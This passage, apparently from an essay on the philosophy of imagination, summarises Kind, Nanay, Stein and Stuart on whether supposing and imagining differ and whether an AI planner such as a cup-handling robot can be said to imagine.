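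In *Why We Need Imagination*, Kind defends imagination as a category against attempts to merge it with others. Kind agrees that philosophers shouldn't rely too heavily on ordinary usage, but argues that supposing is easy and unconstrained while imagining is a skill that can be hard to exercise. Nanay can accept this difference, because he thinks imagery explains it. A position between theirs is also available if Stein is right that imaginative activities can be connected without forming one natural kind. A planner could then share some of those connections but not all of them.

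Stuart would keep the question but doesn't expect an answer. He uses the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. People disagree about what such a concept covers but refuse to split it into several tidier ones, because they share clear examples of it and use it to draw attention to achievements. Stuart suggests that people who deny that AI can imagine may see imagination as something good that makes humans special. They could grant that a program keeps its simulations separate from action and still deny that it has the spontaneity they value.

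If Stuart is right, the sceptic and the engineer could agree about every step of the cup robot's program and still disagree about whether it is "only" optimising. Stuart thinks this argument is worth having because it makes people say what they value about imagination. They can then ask whether AI helps with what they value, for example when artists and scientists build tools to extend their imaginations.
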